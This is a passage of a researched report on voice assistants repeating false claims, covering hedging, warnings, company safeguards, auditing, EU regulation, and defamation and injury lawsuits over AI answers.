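The assistant could also give the case against its answer. Irons and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking experiments in which explanations for and against a claim showed promise but did not eliminate over-reliance.

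People are less likely to accept an answer when they notice a conflict in it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The two kinds of explanation were for different questions, which may account for part of the gap. A listener would have to remember the first number while hearing the second, so a spoken answer should state the disagreement outright.

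Adding a second view roughly doubles the length of an answer, and on a settled question it could do harm. An assistant that gave equal time to leaning forward and tipping the head back for a nosebleed would spread the old advice, tipping the head back, to people who had never heard it. It is also hard to tell how listeners weigh two views. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers can track readers' eyes on a screen but have no comparable instrument for audio.

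### A plainer voice or a neutral manner

Making a voice sound less human seems to be a weak safeguard against over-reliance. In the medical experiment with two German voices, people followed the flat voice about as often as the expressive one. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes and colleagues compared six synthetic voices and found no significant differences in decisions or trust, but with only about 27 people per voice, they could have missed a modest effect. Listeners also like a flat voice less.

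Manner may matter more, judging by the results for the warm chatbot and the authoritative Mandarin voice. A company could avoid both manners without making its assistant sound robotic.

An assistant's use of "I" can raise or lower users' trust in its answers. Cohn and colleagues found that a system that called itself "I" instead of "the system" received higher accuracy ratings and seemed less risky, though only for one kind of question. Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure" was a stronger caution than "it's unclear", and they warn that first-person statements of confidence could worsen over-reliance. An assistant might therefore say "I" only when expressing doubt.

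### Warning people beforehand

A warning before a conversation doesn't make the individual answers longer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants typed messages to a language model that the researchers had told to change their minds about housing policy or another political topic. Some first read that such models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they can be instructed to persuade.

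Without a warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the model argued for. The warning cut this movement by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

This evidence applies only indirectly to voice assistants. The model in these experiments always had an agenda, so the warning was always appropriate. A voice assistant that repeats a false page has no such agenda, and its answers are usually right. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes, and they did not test whether the warning also made people resist accurate information. The stable trust ratings are not enough to tell whether it did.

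The warning is also 57 words long and takes about 23 seconds to speak. An assistant could play it once during setup, but playing it before every question would be impractical. The experiments measured its effect only in the conversation immediately afterward.

### How selective would a hedge have to be?

Half of the AI's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were wrong. A real assistant is right far more often, so careless hedging would fall mostly on right answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right. Let *h* be the share of answers that get a hedge and *r* the drop in acceptance that a hedge causes, each measured separately for right and wrong answers. Hedging prevents more mistakes than it causes when

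$$(1-p)\,h_{\text{wrong}}\,r_{\text{wrong}}>p\,h_{\text{right}}\,r_{\text{right}}$$

The general wording lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and of right answers by 11.7. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time hedged all of 1,000 answers this way, people would reject about 15 more wrong answers and 105 more right ones. For those two increases to be equal, the assistant would have to hedge wrong answers at about seven times the rate of right ones. With the first-person wording, three times the rate would be enough.

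The case for hedging is stronger when errors are dangerous. On these numbers, hedging every answer would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But Kim and colleagues hedged only half of the answers, and people might stop paying attention to a hedge they heard every time.

To hedge selectively, a system must detect when it is likely to be wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. A false page can make this worse, because wrong answers based on one tend to sound confident. A system that hedges when the model's own confidence is low would probably not hedge such an answer, but one that hedges when the retrieved pages disagree still could, unless all the pages shared the mistake.

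Listeners would also have to learn that the hedges mean something, which is hard without feedback on which answers were right.

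## What do companies and the law do once an assistant is in use?

Listeners hear an answer's source, or a warning that the answer is uncertain, only if a company builds that into its product, and companies mostly choose their own safeguards. Regulators and courts have begun to intervene, but nearly all the rules and rulings so far concern written answers, so it is uncertain how they apply to spoken ones.

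### Amazon's agreements with news publishers

Alexa+ repeated none of the false claims in NewsGuard's voice audit. When the auditors asked Amazon why, vice president Leila Rouhi credited partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and more than 200 local newspapers, according to Blachez and colleagues. She also mentioned "comprehensive guardrails", continual testing and customer feedback, but did not say how the guardrails work.

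Amazon's licensing agreements with publishers are well documented. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Amazon was approaching publishers for licences before it launched Alexa+. The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Alexa feature generates entire podcast episodes using AI* describes the resulting agreements as signed. Amazon says the agreements provide "timely, accurate information".

The audit can't show that these agreements caused the clean score. NewsGuard saw only the answers and had no version of Alexa+ without the licensed articles for comparison. Most of the other two assistants' failures came from requests for a fake news script. An assistant can refuse such a request without consulting any articles, so guardrails may explain more of the difference than sources do. On the other prompts, where good sources should matter more, the two assistants failed so rarely that chance could account for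 much of the gap.

Amazon's rivals Google and OpenAI also have news agreements. Google announced one with the Associated Press for Gemini in January 2025, and OpenAI announced one with The Washington Post for ChatGPT that April. The older Alexa drew on Reuters and the Associated Press, according to Axios, yet it read out claims that Full Fact had debunked. Amazon could test its explanation by running the same prompts with and without the licensed articles, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

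The audit also came before Alexa Podcasts, a feature launched in May 2026 that makes an audio programme on almost any topic within minutes. According to TheWrap's *Amazon’s Alexa Will Now Create AI Podcasts From News Articles on Demand*, Amazon says that drawing on its news partners keeps the programmes accurate. A long programme contains many more statements than a short answer, and NewsGuard's score of zero is not evidence of how accurate those statements are.

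### What OpenAI, Google and Apple publish

OpenAI declined to comment on the voice audit, and Google did not answer two emails about it. OpenAI publicly advises users to open a cited source and check its date, which leaves much of the checking to them. According to Connor, Google told the German broadcaster DW that it invests heavily in AI Overviews so that the "vast majority" of answers are accurate. Google gave no error rate, so "vast majority" could mean 90% or 99.9%.

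Companies have sometimes withheld answers on sensitive topics or directed users elsewhere. In March 2024, Google began restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer. After the glue and rocks episode that May, Google said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news and had tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. OpenAI said before the 2024 US election that ChatGPT would direct people who asked certain questions about voting procedures to CanIVote.org, a site run by an association of state election officials.

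Apple suspended AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025, after one appeared under the BBC's name with the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple's main published precautions for Siri AI are source citations and the beta label.

Those restrictions applied to written products and may have changed since. McQue reported in November 2026 that they had not kept election errors out of chatbots in general. To get credit for a restriction, a company would need to publish which questions the restriction covers, whether it applies to speech, and how often it fails.

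### Testing and releasing the voice product

Lin and colleagues put the same questions to text and voice models and showed that a good score in text is weak evidence about a voice assistant. Their results support testing the voice product separately. A full test would play recorded questions, with different accents and some background noise, and score the audio that comes back. Scoring only the text of the replies, as OpenAI mostly did with GPT-4o, would miss a mispronounced number.

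Releasing an assistant in stages limits how many people hear an error before the company finds it. The US standards agency NIST suggested in its 2024 guidance on generative AI that developers consider staged release. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's voice mode to a small group of paying users first, and Apple lets owners choose whether to try Siri AI.

A small release still reveals little unless somebody checks the answers, because users often can't tell when one is wrong. If a fault affects a share *p* of answers, the number a company must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one case is

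$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

That is about 300 answers for a fault that affects one in 100, and about 3,000 for one in 1,000. The calculation assumes that the checked answers are a random sample and that the checkers recognise every error.

Outside audits check the company's own results. Repeating them regularly, as the EBU wanted for its news study, would show whether a product had become worse after an update. Auditors could learn more if companies also gave them the pages the assistant retrieved for each answer.

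### Keeping records and correcting errors

In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the German law firm Grünecker recommends that providers of AI search, chatbots and virtual assistants be able to trace an answer to its sources. For a spoken answer, a useful log would include the words the assistant recognised, its search query, the passages it gave the model and their dates, and the words it spoke. Staff could then tell whether an answer gave the wrong dose because the assistant misheard the drug's name, relied on a false page or hallucinated.

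Such a log would also record what people ask at home about their health. A company could reduce the privacy risk by separating the log from users' accounts and deleting it after a few months, although deletion would make older complaints harder to investigate.

Grünecker also recommends procedures for investigating complaints and for correcting or suppressing false answers. A case before the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), shows how slow correction can be. In January 2026, a Google AI Overview wrongly linked a publishing group to subscription scams. The group's lawyers complained by email on February 2, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar answer. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

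Google's later overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Full Fact's complaint about Alexa stopped the answers it had reported but did not fix the underlying fault. Staff who receive a complaint should therefore look for the cause as well as correct the individual answer. Publishers need a way to complain as much as users do, since an assistant can attribute claims to them that they never made.

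Neither correction reached people who had already received the false answer. A company could in principle notify them, but only if its records still linked answers to accounts. Deleting the records or separating them from accounts removes that link.

Grünecker advises tighter controls for risky subjects, mainly those involving reputation, personality rights and consumer information. The case for treating health and elections specially rests more on Google's restrictions and the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest services to assess risks to public health and electoral processes, among other risks.

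### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. National authorities have been able to enforce the article since August 2, 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). It applies whether or not the law classes a system as high-risk.

The EU amended the Act shortly before that date through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law postponed rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. But the duty to disclose an AI kept its August date. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* notes that the European Commission published its final guidelines on these transparency duties on July 20.

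A separate part of Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Systems on the EU market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply, and newer ones had to comply from the start. Such a mark could help a platform identify a fake radio segment made with a voice assistant, but a person listening to the segment would not notice the mark.

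Disclosing that an assistant is an AI does not make its answers accurate or reveal their source. It could still wrongly advise someone to tip their head back during a nosebleed. Listeners in the Yoursearch experiments believed they were hearing a smart speaker and still found its false answers credible. Disclosure may help people who would otherwise mistake a machine for a person, but users of Alexa or Siri rarely make that mistake.

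Article 50 also gives little direct help to a person harmed by a false answer. The Munich court noted that the AI Act only allowed the publisher to complain to the responsible authority, in addition to remedies under other laws. The Act also leaves the liability rules in the Digital Services Act unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

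On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. The category covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web.

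The DSA requires OpenAI to assess the risks that its service creates for society, take steps to reduce them, and undergo an independent audit at least once a year. These extra duties take effect for OpenAI in January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, so there is no evidence yet on whether they improve answers. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

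The designation could matter for ChatGPT's voice mode, which can also search the web. It is unclear whether the Commission will ask for separate evidence on spoken answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to be resolved only as the Commission supervises the service.

Other voice assistants may instead come under the same rules through the services they are built into. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the DSA can cover a large AI model built into an already designated service. Google Search is already designated, so this reasoning would probably include Search Live, its voice interface. The same reasoning would not automatically include a separate assistant such as Alexa+.

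Even where the DSA applies, it does not require every answer to be true. A company could assess and reduce the overall risk of false health advice, and its assistant could still give some listeners a wrong answer about a medicine.

### Is a composed answer the company's own statement?

The Munich court granted the publisher an interim injunction on May 28, 2026. It ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims and to pay 80% of the court costs. Google said it would appeal.

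Google argued that its overview only summarised other people's pages. But the court pointed out that the overview answered the question in its own words, beginning with "Yes", organised the supposed evidence under its own headings and included instructions for readers. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious company, and the first cited source did not mention the publisher, so the false connection was a hallucination in the sense used here.

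The judges also rejected the argument that readers could check the links. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and the judges applied the same reasoning to an overview that makes sense on its own. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court did not consider speech, but its reasoning seems to fit a spoken answer at least as well, since the listener may have no links to check.

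The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publisher had complained. Once notified, Google could have compared the overview with its sources. The court reasoned that if Google had to do this only for obvious violations, the publisher could have been left without a remedy, because the linked websites had never made the false connection.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the court's theory of liability the unusual part of the case. Four days after the ruling, according to Grünecker, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the results as summaries of outside pages and that the search company supplies only the technical framework. The two rulings do not directly contradict each other because they involved different areas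 of law, but they suggest different outcomes for future cases.

Neither ruling settles whether a company is liable when its assistant accurately repeats a false statement from a page. A major reason Google lost in Munich was that the linked pages did not support the claims, but when an assistant repeats a source's error, the page does support the claim. The company could still be liable for presenting the claim as its own answer, but the case against it would be weaker.

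### Defamation cases in the United States

American courts have not yet agreed on how much a warning protects the company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia in May 2025, a radio host lost a claim over false statements ChatGPT made about him. Benesch, a US law firm, reports that the court relied partly on OpenAI's explicit warnings that answers could be wrong and found that OpenAI lacked the state of mind needed for liability. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) lists the effect of disclaimers among the questions that still matter after the case.

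That question is harder for voice assistants. Someone speaking to a kitchen device may never see a warning printed under a chat window, and very few people read warnings in the terms of service. A court might treat either warning as weaker protection than one beside the answer, but none of the cases described here tested this.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robert Starbuck continue a defamation suit against Google. Starbuck says that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and cited sources that did not exist. Adams (2026) stresses in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the decision rests on a lenient standard for early dismissal, under which success has to be possible rather than probable. The judge did not find Google liable. The decision also leaves open whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for its motion that it can.

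If Starbuck is a public figure, he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. He says he began alerting Google in December 2023, so records of his complaints could become important evidence. He also claims in the suit that false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google argues that Starbuck can't call the AI unreliable and then rely on that number.

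Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has given a clearer account of lost business. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers cancelled contracts after seeing a false claim in Google search results that the state had sued the company. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that Google had asked too late to move the case to federal court, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reported. The ruling did not settle who was responsible for the false claim.

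The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two newer suits in which the plaintiffs say AI summaries overstated allegations in real documents. It counts them as the eighth and ninth US suits over defamatory AI output and notes that people often bring similar claims against newspapers. A model can thus create legal risk by dropping the qualifications in a cautious source.

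Another possible defence for US companies is Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that the law does not cover content an AI generates. On that view, an older assistant that read out a website's snippet would have had a stronger defence than one that composes its own answer from the same page.

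### Wrong advice that defames nobody

Defamation law protects reputations, so it doesn't help a listener who follows bad first aid advice or misses a voting deadline because of a wrong answer. That person would need another legal basis, such as negligence or product liability, and would have to show that the answer caused the harm. Without a record, it could be difficult to prove even what the assistant said.

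A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The case concerns a chatbot rather than a voice assistant, but the alleged injury comes from relying on an answer. That makes it closer to the danger of a false spoken reply about medicine than a dispute over someone's reputation would be.
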